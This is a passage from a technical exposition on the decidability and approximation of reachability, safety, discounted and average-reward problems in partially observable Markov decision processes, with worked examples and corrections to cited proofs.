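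If the run is genuine, every game is balanced, and the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect" are equally likely. If the run is false, at least one game compares unequal numbers and favours "different" by a factor of 2,048 or more, while no game favours "same". The games are independent, so their probabilities multiply, making "incorrect" at least 2,048 times as likely as "correct".

Almost every attempt ends without a verdict, so the agent submits the run repeatedly. The POMDP moves to the target at the first "correct" verdict and to the dead end after ten "incorrect" verdicts. (Condon and Lipton use a slightly different rule with the same effect.) An agent that keeps submitting a genuine run gets ten "incorrect" verdicts in a row with probability 2⁻¹⁰, less than 0.001, so with enough copies it reaches the target with probability above 0.99. If the machine never halts, every run the agent can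 submit is false. Each verdict is then "correct" with probability at most 1/2,049, so the chance of a "correct" verdict within ten verdicts is below 0.005. Submitting a different false run each time does not help, because the same bound applies to every false run.

The reachability value is therefore above 0.99 if the machine halts and below 0.01 if it does not. Rote notes that we can bring these values as close to 1 and 0 as we like by replacing 12 with a larger number and waiting for more than ten verdicts.

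Successful plans are extremely long. Rote estimates that a genuine run of m steps needs roughly 5 · 4^(m²) copies, or about 8 · 10⁶⁰ for m = 10. By the same estimate, 10⁵⁰ copies of the 10-step run still succeed with probability below one in a billion.

Madani and colleagues showed that the same gap exists in planning. No algorithm can find, for every planning problem, a plan at least one hundredth as likely to succeed as the best one, because calculating that plan's chance of success would show which side of the gap the problem is on. The same is true for total and average rewards, but not for discounted ones. These results hold whether the agent has unlimited memory or must use a finite-state controller of any size, as *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (2013) points out for undecidability results of this kind. The plans in the proof are finite, and a finite-state controller can carry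 out any finite plan.

### Amplifying a small advantage

In 2010, Gimbert and Oualhadj found another way to obtain the gap. They start from the threshold problem, where the margin may be tiny, and widen the margin with an added construction, which Fijalkow later simplified.

The machinery has five states: a start, a left state, a right state, the target and a dead end. The agent has two actions, "simulate" and "check". At the start, "check" sends the run to the left or right state with equal probability, and "simulate" does nothing. In the left state, "simulate" keeps the run there with probability x and otherwise sends it back to the start. In the right state, it does the same with 1 − x in place of x. "Check" leads from the left state to the target and from the right state to the dead end.

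One round consists of a "check" followed by n simulations. At the end of it, the run is in the left state with probability p = ½xⁿ, in the right state with probability q = ½(1 − x)ⁿ, and otherwise back at the start. The next "check" ends the run in the first two cases and begins another round in the third. After N rounds, the probability of having reached the target is

p/(p + q) · (1 − (1 − p − q)ᴺ⁻¹).

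The exponent is N − 1 because no "check" follows the last round. The first factor is the probability that a decided run is a win, and the second is the probability that the run has been decided. For example, if x = 0.6 and n = 10, then p is 0.00302 and q is 0.0000524, so a decided run has ended at the target with probability 0.983. After 1,024 rounds, the run has been decided with probability 0.957. The agent has therefore reached the target with probability 0.941 after 11,264 actions.

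Longer rounds make wins more likely relative to losses but rarer overall, so the agent needs more rounds. With 2ⁿ rounds, the expected number of wins grows in proportion to (2x)ⁿ, which is unbounded when x is above 1/2. For x = 0.6, it grows in proportion to 1.2ⁿ.

| Simulations per round | Rounds | Actions | Wins among decided runs | Probability of reaching the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 192 | 0.884 | 0.665 |
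| 10 | 1,024 | 11,264 | 0.983 | 0.941 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 524,288 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 22,020,096 | 0.9997 | 0.9997 |

If x is at most 1/2, the left state is never more likely than the right one at the end of a round, so no plan reaches the target with probability above 1/2. The value of this small model therefore jumps from 1/2 to 1 as x passes 1/2. An engineer who has measured x as 0.50 ± 0.01 does not know which value applies, and if x is exactly 1/2, more precise measurements will not resolve this.

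Undecidability remains even when the exact probabilities do not affect the answer. Fijalkow, Gimbert and colleagues (2017) studied automata for which only the possible transitions are known, with the probabilities left open. Some of these automata have value 1 for every choice of probabilities, and others have it for none. No algorithm can separate these two groups.

### Putting an automaton in place of x

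We can prove the gap theorem by replacing the fixed number x with D(w), the probability that an automaton D accepts a word w. We choose D so that its threshold problem is undecidable for the threshold 1/2.

A copy of D replaces each of the left and right states. The agent enters a word w letter by letter and then presses "end", instead of pressing "simulate". In the left copy, the run stays on the left if D accepted w and otherwise returns to the start. In the right copy, the run stays on the right if D did not accept w and otherwise returns to the start. Entering a word and pressing "end" therefore has the same effect as one simulation with x = D(w).

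If some word has D(w) above 1/2, the agent can use that word every time and, by the calculation above, reach the target with probability arbitrarily close to 1. If no word does, every word the agent enters is at least as favourable to the right copy as to the left, even if the agent keeps changing words. The target is then never more likely than the dead end, so the value is at most 1/2. An algorithm that separated value 1 from values of at most 1/2 would therefore solve the threshold problem for D, which is undecidable.

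The original version by Gimbert and Oualhadj flips the coin between left and right only once, before the first round. The agent must then choose the number of rounds carefully, because too few cause failure on one side and too many cause failure on the other. Fijalkow's version flips the coin again in every round, so extra rounds do no harm. Rote found a small mistake in both papers. If a word can bring D back to its starting state, the agent can press "check" without having pressed "end", and the run may reach the target when it should not. Rote fixes this by giving D a new starting state that it never returns to, or by showing that such moves help the two sides equally.

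If D has d states, the amplified model has only 2d + 3, by Rote's count. A seven-state automaton from the previous section needs one more state to move its threshold from 1/7 to 1/2, so models with about twenty states are enough to rule out approximation.

### Values of exactly 1

The gap theorem also implies that the value 1 problem, which was open until 2010, is undecidable. This is the limit-sure problem for reachability, which is to decide whether a blind POMDP can reach its target with probability arbitrarily close to 1. An algorithm for it would answer "yes" on models with value 1 and "no" on the rest, so it would separate the two sides of the gap, which the theorem shows is impossible.

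The value 1 problem is harder than the threshold problem, for which a search can at least confirm every "yes". Finding one plan is not enough to confirm that a value is 1, because there must be a plan that succeeds with probability above 0.9, another above 0.99, and so on without end. Fijalkow (2014) explains in *What is known about the Value 1 Problem for Probabilistic Automata?* that the problem is equivalent to the Büchi question at the end of the previous section, about visiting the target states infinitely often with positive probability. So no algorithm can confirm every "yes" to the value 1 problem, and none can confirm every "no".

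One half of this equivalence has a short proof. Let the agent play a finite word and then take a "restart" action, which ends the run in failure unless the automaton has accepted the word. If the value is 1, the agent can choose successive words that fail with probability at most 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. The chance of ever failing is then at most 1/2, so the run passes infinitely many restarts with probability at least 1/2. If the value is v < 1, the run passes k restarts with probability at most vᵏ, which tends to zero as k grows.

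Therefore, no algorithm can compute, for every model, a distance such that the model's value is either 1 or at least that far below 1. If one could, searching for a plan whose success probability is closer to 1 than that distance would confirm every "yes". *Deciding the Value 1 Problem of Probabilistic Leaktight Automata* (2011) gives a formula for such a distance for a restricted class of models called leaktight automata, but the distance is tiny. For two states and a smallest transition probability of 1/2, the formula guarantees only that a value below 1 is at most 1 − 2⁻ᴹ, where M is 2 to the power 196,608.

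Fijalkow, Gimbert and Oualhadj proved that the value 1 problem is undecidable even for probabilistic automata with a single random transition, although the threshold problem is decidable for these automata.

### Isolated thresholds

Another way around undecidability would be to allow only isolated thresholds. A threshold is isolated if, for some ε > 0, every word's acceptance probability is at least ε away from it. Rabin proved in 1963 that an ordinary finite automaton, without randomness, can then recognise the words whose acceptance probability is above the threshold.

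The threshold problem is decidable if every word's probability is at least ε from the threshold and the verifier knows ε. Words on opposite sides then differ in probability by at least 2ε, so if two beliefs are close enough, any sequence of actions leads from both to the same side. Finitely many small cells cover the space of beliefs. If a word above the threshold passes through the same cell twice, cutting out the part in between leaves a shorter word that is still above the threshold. So if any word is above the threshold, some word no longer than the number of cells is too, and the algorithm needs to try only finitely many words.

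The difficulty is finding ε. Bertoni, Mauri and Torelli proved in 1977 that no algorithm can decide whether a given threshold is isolated. Fijalkow, Gimbert and Oualhadj showed in *Pushing undecidability of the isolation problem for probabilistic automata* that the problem remains undecidable even with only one random transition. The value 1 problem is a special case, since a value of 1 means that the threshold 1 is not isolated. *Decidability of cutpoint isolation for probabilistic finite automata on letter-bounded inputs* (2020) gives an algorithm for words restricted to, roughly, a block of one letter, then a block of another, and so on in a fixed order. The algorithm decides whether the threshold is isolated and, if it is, computes a margin.

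The gap in Condon and Lipton's theorem differs from an isolated threshold. If the machine halts, the value is above 0.99, but many individual plans succeed with probability close to 1/2. Each further copy of the genuine run in a plan raises its success probability by a tiny amount, so as copies are added, the probability comes very close to every number between 1/2 and 0.99.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

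Searching through longer and longer plans gives a lower bound on the reachability value that never falls and, on every POMDP, converges to the true value. But no algorithm can always tell how far the bound still is from the true value, since that would amount to approximating the value. In the counter-machine example with a run of ten steps, the bound would stay close to zero for an astronomically long time before it began to climb towards 0.99.

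No method can do the same for upper bounds. If a method's sound upper bounds converged to the true value on every model, one could run it alongside the plan search until the two bounds were within 0.1 of each other. This would approximate the value to within 0.1, which no algorithm can do for every model. So every sound method has models on which its upper bounds stay some distance above the value.

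For every sound method of computing upper bounds on the probability of success, there is a POMDP in which no policy succeeds with probability above 0.01 but the method's upper bound stays above 0.99 forever. Otherwise, for every two-counter machine that never halts, the method would eventually bring the upper bound for the corresponding POMDP down to 0.99 or less. An algorithm could then run the machine and the method side by side until either the machine halted or the bound fell to 0.99 or less, which would prove that the machine never halts. This algorithm would decide the halting problem, which is impossible.

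The same argument strengthens the previous section's result about proof systems. There, the unprovable bound could have held by only a tiny margin. If ordinary set theory is sound, there is a blind POMDP whose value is below 0.01 but for which set theory cannot prove even that the value is at most 0.99.

Much of the current work on synthesis establishes only lower bounds. Raskin (2026), for example, combines sampling, a method for learning automata from queries, and a model checker to build finite-state controllers with formal guarantees. These guarantees cover only the controller found, not every possible policy.

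To show that an attacker cannot cause a disaster, a verifier needs the missing upper bound on the attacker's probability of success. Suppose the best attack found so far succeeds with probability 0.05, and the upper bound has stopped improving at 0.4. There may be a better, longer attack that the search has not reached, or the bound may be loose, and no general procedure can determine which.

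## Which probabilities and rewards can still be approximated?

The highest probability of avoiding a state, called the safety value, can still be approximated, although the gap theorem rules out approximating the highest probability of reaching one. *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm that computes the safety value of any POMDP to within any given margin of error.

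This is consistent with the previous section. A run avoids the bad state exactly when it does not reach it, so the safety value is 1 minus the lowest probability of reaching that state over all policies, whereas the gap theorem concerns the highest probability.

### Designing a safe policy and bounding every policy

Which of these numbers a verifier needs depends on who chooses the actions and what they want.

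| Who chooses | Aim | Number needed | Can an algorithm approximate it for every POMDP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | avoid a bad state | highest probability of avoiding it | yes |
| Designer | reach a goal | highest probability of reaching it | no |
| Attacker | cause a disaster | highest probability of reaching it | no |
| Attacker | keep the system from its goal | highest probability of avoiding the goal | yes |

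In variant A of the crossing example, the safety value is 1 because the car can watch forever. An attacker who controls the same car can watch until one intention leads by ten signals and then do the opposite of what the pedestrian wants, so the car fails with probability close to 1. Both values are easy to find here, but only the safety value has an algorithm that works for every model.

The last row of the table helps with some verification problems. To check whether a system reaches its goal with probability at least 0.9 under every policy, a verifier needs the safety value of a model in which the goal counts as the bad state.

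### Why the algorithm for safety works

Consider a machine that is either sound or cracked, with probability 1/2 each. A cracked machine has a 1/2 chance of breaking at each step, and a sound one never breaks. The operator can only run the machine and see whether it has broken. After n steps without a break, the probability that the machine is cracked is 1/(2ⁿ + 1), which gives 1/3, 1/5 and 1/9 for the first three steps. This probability keeps falling but never reaches zero, so the process can pass through infinitely many beliefs without the operator ever being certain that the machine is sound.

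The algorithm avoids this endless sequence by stopping at beliefs that are safe enough. It first finds every set of states from which some policy never fails. There are finitely many sets, and the next section explains why an algorithm can test each one. For a tolerance ε, a belief is near-safe if it assigns probability at least 1 − ε to one of these sets. From a near-safe belief, the policy for that set fails with probability at most ε. For ε = 0.1, the machine's belief becomes near-safe after four steps without a break, when the probability of a crack is 1/17. The machine reaches that point with probability 1/2 + 1/32 = 0.531. The safety value, which is actually 0.5, therefore lies between 0.9 · 0.531 = 0.478 and 0.531.

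This works in general only if no policy can stay forever among beliefs that are not near-safe, which Bertrand and colleagues show. Suppose a belief in a model with n states is not near-safe. Removing every state whose probability is below ε/n removes a total probability below ε, so the remaining states hold more than 1 − ε. No policy can be certain of avoiding failure from the remaining set, since otherwise the belief would be near-safe.

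Failure must also be possible within a bounded number of steps. For each k, some sets of states allow a policy that is certain to avoid failure for k steps. As k grows, this collection of sets can only shrink, and once it stays the same for one step, it never changes again. There are at most 2ⁿ − 1 sets, so the collection is final after that many steps. From any set outside the final collection, every policy therefore has some path to failure within a fixed number of steps. The probability of that path has a positive lower bound, because each transition on it has at least the smallest positive probability in the model. Hence there is a constant β > 0, the same for all policies, such that a run that is not yet near-safe fails or becomes near-safe within 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps with probability at least β. The probability that a run does neither through m such periods is at most (1 − β)ᵐ, which tends to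 zero as m grows.

The algorithm can therefore explore the beliefs to increasing depth. At each depth, the highest probability of having reached a near-safe belief, multiplied by 1 − ε, is a lower bound on the safety value. The highest probability of having reached such a belief or still being undecided is an upper bound. The bounds converge to within the tolerance, which the user can make arbitrarily small. The algorithm also yields a policy that is nearly as safe as the best one. This policy follows the best plan found until the belief is near-safe, then switches to the policy that protects the likely states.

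The guaranteed speed is terrible. The constant in the proof is

β = (1 − ε) · min(ν, ε/n) to the power 2ⁿ⁺¹,

where ν is the smallest positive transition probability. For the machine, which has three states including "broken", this gives about 2 · 10⁻²⁴, although in fact an undecided machine breaks at the next step with probability above 0.05. For ten states and ε = 0.1, β is below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰. The proof shows that the calculation always ends, but gives no useful limit on how long it takes.

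The same method fails for reachability because a policy for reaching a target can stall. Suppose the signals in variant A were right only half the time. Watching would give the car no information, and its best chance of success would be 1/2. But if the car keeps watching, its run stays undecided, so an upper bound that counts undecided runs as possible successes stays at 1 at every depth. This is easy to fix here because the belief never moves from 1/2 and an algorithm can detect the loop. The gap theorem shows that no fix works for every model with infinitely many beliefs. Stalling does not help a policy avoid failure, because in each further period among undecided beliefs the run has a probability of at least β of failing or leaving those beliefs.

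### Only ties are undecidable

The exact threshold problem for safety is still undecidable. We can adapt the proof for reachability, which gave each word w a score C(w) that exceeds 1/8 exactly when w solves the Post correspondence puzzle. The agent earned that score by playing w and then "stop". For safety, the obstacle is an agent that never stops and so never fails. To remove it, let each ordinary action end the run with probability 0.01, whatever the hidden state. A run that ends in this way becomes permanently safe with probability 1/8 and fails otherwise. When the agent plays "stop", the run becomes safe if it counts as a success in the old construction, and fails otherwise. If w has n actions, the agent stays safe with probability

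1/8 + 0.99ⁿ · (C(w) − 1/8).

This exceeds 1/8 if and only if C(w) does, and an agent that never stops is safe with probability exactly 1/8. An algorithm for the safety threshold would therefore solve the puzzle.

When the puzzle has no solution, the safety value of this model is exactly 1/8, which is the threshold. The undecidability proof needs this tie. If the safety value differs from the threshold, an algorithm can approximate it with smaller and smaller error margins until the threshold lies outside the margin, and then answer. The algorithm runs forever only when the two are equal. For reachability, the problem is undecidable even when the value is far from the threshold.

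The algorithm is also consistent with the negative result of Madani and colleagues about avoiding bad states, because that result concerns the exact threshold. The result that rules out approximation is about words that an automaton accepts with high or low probability, which is a reachability question. Bertrand and colleagues point out that none of the earlier results rules out approximating the safety value.

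The undecidability of ties matters little in practice. A designer who wants a policy that is safe with probability 0.999 can accept 0.9989, and if no policy achieves 0.999, an algorithm can prove that none achieves 0.9991. The wide unprovable gaps of the previous section do not occur here.

If any policy is safe with probability above a threshold, then some finite-state controller is too, as *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) states. The paper's proof relies on a lemma that a run that stays safe forever almost surely reaches a belief from which safety is certain. This lemma is false as stated. The sound machine above is a counterexample, since it runs forever but the believed probability of a crack never reaches zero. The theorem still holds, because the proof can use beliefs from which safety is nearly certain instead. A controller can follow the original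 policy for a long but fixed number of steps and switch to a protective policy when it reaches such a belief, with an arbitrarily small loss in the probability of safety.

### Discounted rewards

Discounting makes approximation much easier. If no reward is larger than R in absolute value, everything from step N onwards contributes at most

γᴺR + γᴺ⁺¹R + γᴺ⁺²R + … = γᴺR/(1 − γ).

An algorithm can therefore find the best plan for N steps and ignore the rest, with an error of at most this amount. For γ = 0.99, R = 1 and an error of 0.01, the condition is 100 · 0.99ᴺ ≤ 0.01, or 0.99ᴺ ≤ 0.0001. Taking logarithms gives N ≥ 916.4, so 917 steps are enough. For the same R and error, 149 steps are enough with γ = 0.95, and 11,508 with γ = 0.999.

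A calculation over a finite number of steps can still be infeasible. With two possible observations at each step, there are 2⁹¹⁷, or about 10²⁷⁶, observation sequences of length 917. But the error bound holds for every POMDP, and the guarantees for the point-based solvers in a later section are based on it. Fijalkow and colleagues note that most applications of POMDPs, including those in robotics, medicine and dialogue systems, use discounted rewards or a fixed number of steps. This helps explain how POMDPs can be so widely used even though their basic verification question is undecidable.

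The exact threshold is undecidable here too, and the proof is almost the same as for safety. Instead of ending the run with probability 0.01, let each ordinary action earn (1 − γ)/8, and let "stop" end the game with a reward of 1 if the run counts as a success. The ordinary actions in a word of length n earn (1 − γⁿ)/8 in total after discounting, and "stop" adds γⁿC(w) on average. The total is

1/8 + γⁿ · (C(w) − 1/8),

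which exceeds 1/8 if and only if w solves the puzzle. An agent that never stops earns exactly 1/8, so again only ties cause trouble.

Approximation also remains possible under some uncertainty about the model. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) reports that discounted values can still be approximated to any precision in robust POMDPs, in which an adversary picks the transition probabilities from a given range at every step. Among measures other than the average reward, the threshold problem is undecidable for conditional value-at-risk, which averages over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes. The paper leaves open whether the discounted threshold problem is decidable for two other measures, one that subtracts a penalty for variance and one that weights rewards exponentially.

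### Safety as a discounted reward

Many solvers expect discounted rewards. Chakraborty and colleagues translate safety into that form by giving a reward of −1 when a run enters a bad state, then moving the run to a state where nothing further happens, and giving 0 everywhere else. Without discounting, a run that fails has a total of −1 and a safe run has 0, so 1 plus the expected total equals the probability of staying safe. With discounting, a failure at step k lowers the total by only γᵏ.

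With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1 for failing at step 1,000 is discounted to 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Suppose a robot can either attempt a repair, which destroys it immediately with probability 0.01 and otherwise makes it safe forever, or skip the repair and certainly fail at step 1,000. The expected discounted penalty is 0.01 with the repair and about 0.00004 without it, so a solver that maximises the discounted reward will choose certain failure. The solver will choose the repair if γ is above about 0.9954, but this threshold would be closer to 1 if the failure came at step 10,000.

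As the discount factor γ approaches 1, each policy's discounted score approaches its probability of staying safe. But no single γ below 1 keeps the error small for every policy, because a policy that waits long enough and then deliberately fails has a score close to 1 and a safety probability of 0. This contradicts the claim by Chakraborty and colleagues that, for any permitted error, some γ close enough to 1 makes a good discounted score imply a good probability of staying safe.

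A run that never fails incurs no penalty, so a policy's discounted score is never below its safety probability. The best discounted score over all policies is therefore an upper bound on the safety value for every γ, and a verifier can use it as one. This bound converges to the safety value as γ approaches 1. Runs that never become near-safe fail at a guaranteed minimum rate, given by the constant β from above, so discounting hardly reduces the penalty for their failures once γ is close enough to 1. This requires 1 − γ to be small compared with β, and the general formula gives a β of 10⁻²⁴ even for three states.

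In their experiments, Chakraborty and colleagues use DESPOT, a planner that samples possible futures, with its default discount factor of 0.95. The penalty for a failure is then 0.006 at step 100 and about 5 · 10⁻²³ at step 1,000. They acknowledge that they have not measured the resulting error in each example and that problems with longer horizons may be more sensitive to it. The discount does not invalidate the final guarantee, because DESPOT only suggests actions. A finite-state controller is learned from those actions, and the model checker Storm computes its true, undiscounted probability of staying safe. A poor discount factor can therefore make the method miss a safe controller, but not accept an unsafe one.

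The researchers tested the method on random grids in which a tenth of the cells are holes and the robot cannot tell the safe cells apart. The required probability of never falling into a hole was 0.5. The method found a controller for all five grids of size 5 × 5, two of five at 10 × 10, one of five at 15 × 15 and none at 20 × 20. PAYNT's direct search solved 19 of the 20 grids with a controller that has a single memory state. Discounting may partly explain this difference, but the experiment did not test that because it did not vary γ. Storm, exploring beliefs on its own, examined between 3 and 18 million beliefs per grid on average. It found no policy with a guaranteed safety probability above 0, because it had no safe way to continue from the beliefs where it stopped. An algorithm that always works in theory could also have to examine a similar number of beliefs.

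### Long-run average reward

Unlike discounted reward, long-run average reward does not depend on the rewards in any finite stretch of time. An agent can lose every reward in its first million steps without changing its average, so stopping the calculation after N steps gives no bound on the error.

Average reward includes safety as a special case. If the agent earns 1 per step until it fails and 0 afterward, its expected average reward is its probability of staying safe, which an algorithm can approximate. But average reward also includes reachability, so no algorithm can approximate it for every POMDP. Algorithms can approximate it for some restricted classes, such as the revealing POMDPs discussed later.

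Krishnendu Chatterjee, Raimundo Saona and Bruno Ziliotto proved that, for every POMDP and every ε > 0, some finite-state controller achieves an expected average reward within ε of the best possible.

A small game shows why "near-optimal" is needed. A coin lies under a cup, heads or tails with equal probability, and is never moved. At each step the agent either looks, which earns nothing and shows the correct side with probability 0.85, or bets on a side, which earns 1 if the bet is right. The agent never learns whether its bets were right. One policy is to look at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and otherwise bet on the side seen more often. Because the agent looks infinitely often, its bets are eventually always right. The looks become so rare that they don't lower the long-run average reward, which is 1.

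No finite-state controller can match this average of 1. It would have to look at only a vanishing fraction of steps, and with finitely many memory states it would eventually settle on one side and never look again. But any finite series of looks that makes it settle on heads could also have occurred with the coin on tails. A controller that waits for a lead of three looks and then always bets on the leading side earns 0.995 on average, and requiring a larger lead brings the average as close to 1 as desired.

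The theorem makes the threshold problem for average reward semi-decidable, since an algorithm can evaluate all controllers in order of size and stop when one exceeds the threshold. The lower bounds it finds converge to the true value. No algorithm can calculate, from the model and ε, how many memory states a controller needs to come within ε of that value. If one could, searching all controllers of that size would approximate the average reward of every POMDP, and therefore the reachability value.

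## Can a verifier at least settle what happens with probability one?

An algorithm can decide for any POMDP whether some policy reaches the target with probability exactly 1, and whether some policy reaches it with probability above 0. The answers depend only on which transitions and observations are possible, not on their exact probabilities. The limit-sure question, whether policies can bring the probability arbitrarily close to 1, does depend on the exact probabilities. This is the value 1 problem, and it is undecidable.

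Variant A of the crossing example has value 1, yet no policy succeeds with probability 1, because waiting for a larger lead reduces the car's uncertainty but never removes it.

### Working with belief supports

Suppose the car in variant A can also flash its headlights. With probability 0.3 the pedestrian answers with a gesture that reveals their true intention, and otherwise does not react. In this variant C, a short calculation on belief supports proves that some policy succeeds with probability 1.

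After an action and an observation, the new support consists of the states that the action could have led to from some state in the old support and that could have produced the observation. The belief-support MDP is the finite, fully observable model whose states are these supports. For variant C, it has the final supports {success} and {failure} and the following moves.

| Support | Watch | Flash | Yield | Drive |
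|---|---|---|---|---|
| {cross, wait} | {cross, wait} | {cross}, {wait} or {cross, wait} | {success} or {failure} | {success} or {failure} |
| {cross} | {cross} | {cross} | {success} | {failure} |
| {wait} | {wait} | {wait} | {failure} | {success} |

To find the supports from which some policy never enters a bad state, an algorithm takes two steps:

1. Delete every support that contains a bad state.
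2. Forbid every action that could lead to a deleted support, and delete any support that has no allowed action left. Repeat until nothing changes.

Reachability needs a third step:

3. Delete a support if, for any state in it, no sequence of allowed actions and possible outcomes leads from that state to the target. Then go back to step 2, and stop when neither step deletes anything.

In variant C, step 1 deletes {failure}. Step 2 forbids "drive" at {cross}, "yield" at {wait}, and both actions at {cross, wait}. Step 3 deletes nothing, because from either intention the car can flash, see a gesture and act on it. The starting support remains, so some policy succeeds with probability 1.

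In variant A, the car has no headlights to flash, and the only allowed action at {cross, wait} is to watch, which leads back to the same support. The first two steps keep this support, so the car can stay safe forever. Step 3 deletes it, so the car cannot be sure of success.

*Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2014) shows that on the surviving supports, it is enough to pick an allowed action at random at every step. In variant C, a car following this policy watches and flashes in random order until it sees a gesture, then eventually picks the right final action. The result also makes it possible to approximate the lowest expected total cost when every step has a positive cost and the agent has to reach the target with probability 1. An algorithm first computes the surviving supports, then approximates the cost with calculations over a finite number of steps.

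The agent must be able to observe when it has reached the target. Otherwise, the support may contain both the target and other states forever, even though the run has almost surely arrived. We can give the target its own observation. This does not help the agent, because nothing it does after arriving matters, so without that observation it could always have acted as if it had not yet arrived.

### Why the probabilities drop out

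Suppose a policy succeeds with probability 1 from some belief. Its success probability is the average of its success probabilities from the individual states, weighted by the belief. None of these can exceed 1, so the average is 1 only if the policy succeeds with probability 1 from every state in the belief's support. The policy therefore succeeds with probability 1 from every other belief with the same support.

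The exact values of the nonzero transition probabilities don't matter, for a similar reason. Under the random policy, a path to the target exists from every possible combination of state and support. There are finitely many combinations, so for some N and some p > 0, the run reaches the target within N steps with probability at least p from any of them. The probability that it has not arrived after kN steps is at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which tends to zero as k grows. If the pedestrian gestured with probability 0.001 instead of 0.3, p would be much smaller and the car would need 1,000 flashes on average instead of about three, but it would still succeed with probability 1.

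An almost-sure guarantee therefore does not limit how long success may take. It also holds even if the model's probabilities are wrong, provided the model is right about which ones are zero. If a gesture were misleading once in a billion times, no policy would succeed with probability 1, although the car could still make its probability of success as close to 1 as it liked.

Step 3 checks every state in a support separately, because the support alone can be misleading. Suppose the target is "broken" for the machine from the previous section, which is either sound or cracked. While the machine runs, the support is {sound, cracked}, and each step leads either back to this support or to {broken}. A run of the belief-support MDP therefore reaches {broken} with probability 1. The real machine breaks with probability only 1/2, since a sound one never does. The belief-support MDP in effect redraws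 at every step whether the machine is cracked. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020) present almost-sure reachability in a POMDP as equivalent to almost-sure reachability in its belief-support MDP in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*. This example contradicts that equivalence, but their main algorithm is unaffected because it requires a path to the target from every possible state.

Safety does not need this extra check, since an almost-surely safe policy must rule out every possible failure. Almost-sure and limit-sure safety are also equivalent, which *Probabilistic Automata on Infinite Words* (Chatterjee, 2009) proves for blind models. Let n be the number of states and η the smallest positive transition probability. Any failure that is possible within 2ⁿ steps has probability at least η to the power 2ⁿ. So if a word fails with a smaller probability, no failure is possible in its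 first 2ⁿ steps. Some support must occur twice in those steps, and the agent can repeat the part of the word between the two occurrences forever without risk.

Some questions about positive probability are easier. An algorithm can decide whether some policy reaches the target with positive probability just by looking for a path to the target in the graph of possible transitions, because an agent that picks its actions at random follows any such path with positive probability. To stay safe forever with positive probability, the agent needs a positive chance of safely reaching a state from which some policy is certain to avoid failure. For the machine, "sound" is such a state, although the operator never learns that the machine is in it.

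### The exponential cost

A POMDP with n states can have 2ⁿ − 1 supports, and no algorithm can decide almost-sure reachability in polynomial time. In *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes*, Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2009) prove that the problem is EXPTIME-complete. An algorithm can therefore solve it in time exponential in the size of the model, and every other problem solvable in exponential time can be translated into it in polynomial time. Some of those problems provably need exponential time, which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for almost-sure reachability.

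The hardness proof starts from a game between a player with partial information and an opponent. Such games can simulate an alternating Turing machine, a model of computation in which two players take turns choosing the next step. Chatterjee and colleagues replace the opponent with random choices. Because the game always ends within a bounded number of steps, any sequence of opponent moves that would defeat the player now has positive probability. A policy therefore wins with probability 1 only if it would win against every sequence of moves the opponent could make.

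Another construction in the same paper shows why policies may need exponential memory. A hidden random choice puts the run into one of several loops, whose lengths are the first few prime numbers. The action "tick" moves the run one state along its loop. The action "finish" reaches the goal from the last state of a loop and fails everywhere else. The agent gets no observations, so it can't tell which loop it is in and has to wait until the run would be in the last state whichever loop was chosen. With loops of length 2, 3, 5 and 7, this first happens after 210 ticks. With the first ten primes, the loops have 129 states in total, but the agent must count to 6,469,693,230. A controller with fewer memory states than that cannot succeed with probability 1, even if it acts at random.

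Almost-sure reachability is slightly easier for blind POMDPs, where it is PSPACE-complete. An algorithm can therefore solve it with polynomial memory, although all known methods take exponential time in the worst case.

### Systems that run forever

Deciding whether the agent can visit the target infinitely often with probability 1, which is the Büchi objective, has the same complexity as deciding whether it can reach the target with probability 1. The algorithm is also nearly the same, since the agent only has to be able to reach the target again from every state it might be in. But some combinations of objective and question are undecidable. The following table gives the classification from Chatterjee and colleagues' 2013 paper on ω-regular objectives, where "exponential" means EXPTIME-complete.

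| Objective | Positive probability, any policy | Positive probability, finite memory | Almost-sure, any policy | Almost-sure, finite memory | Limit-sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | exponential | exponential | exponential | exponential | exponential |
| Reachability | polynomial | polynomial | exponential | exponential | undecidable |
| Büchi | undecidable | exponential | exponential | exponential | undecidable |
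| coBüchi | exponential | exponential | undecidable | exponential | undecidable |
| Parity | undecidable | exponential | undecidable | exponential | undecidable |

Restricting policies to finite memory changes nothing for safety and reachability, because a finite-state controller can do whatever any policy can for these questions. The undecidable limit-sure problems stay undecidable with finite memory. The undecidable entries for parity follow from those for Büchi and coBüchi, which are special cases of parity.

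Christel Baier, Nathalie Bertrand and Marcus Größer proved the two central negative results in 2008. No algorithm can decide whether some policy satisfies a Büchi objective with positive probability, or whether some policy satisfies a coBüchi objective with probability 1.

### Why these problems need infinite memory

Suppose the car of variant A drives on after each success and meets another pedestrian, whose intention is again random, while a failure ends the run. The car can then achieve the Büchi objective of succeeding infinitely often with positive probability. It can wait for a lead of one signal at the first crossing, two at the second, three at the third and so on. Its failure probabilities are then 0.15, 0.030, 0.0055 and so on, which shrink fast enough that the probability of never failing is 0.819.

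A finite-state controller cannot do this. If it starts a crossing in a memory state from which it might eventually act, some finite sequence of signals makes it act. The pedestrian could have the other intention despite those signals, so the controller fails at that crossing with positive probability. There are only finitely many memory states, so this probability has a positive lower bound. Over infinitely many crossings, the controller therefore eventually fails with probability 1, even if it always waits for a lead of ten signals, which lowers the risk to about 3 in 100 million per crossing.

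This shows how the two versions of the question can have different answers, but it doesn't prove that either is undecidable. For Büchi objectives, undecidability follows from the equivalence with the value 1 problem. For coBüchi objectives, we can prove it with the "simulate" and "check" actions we used earlier to amplify a small advantage.

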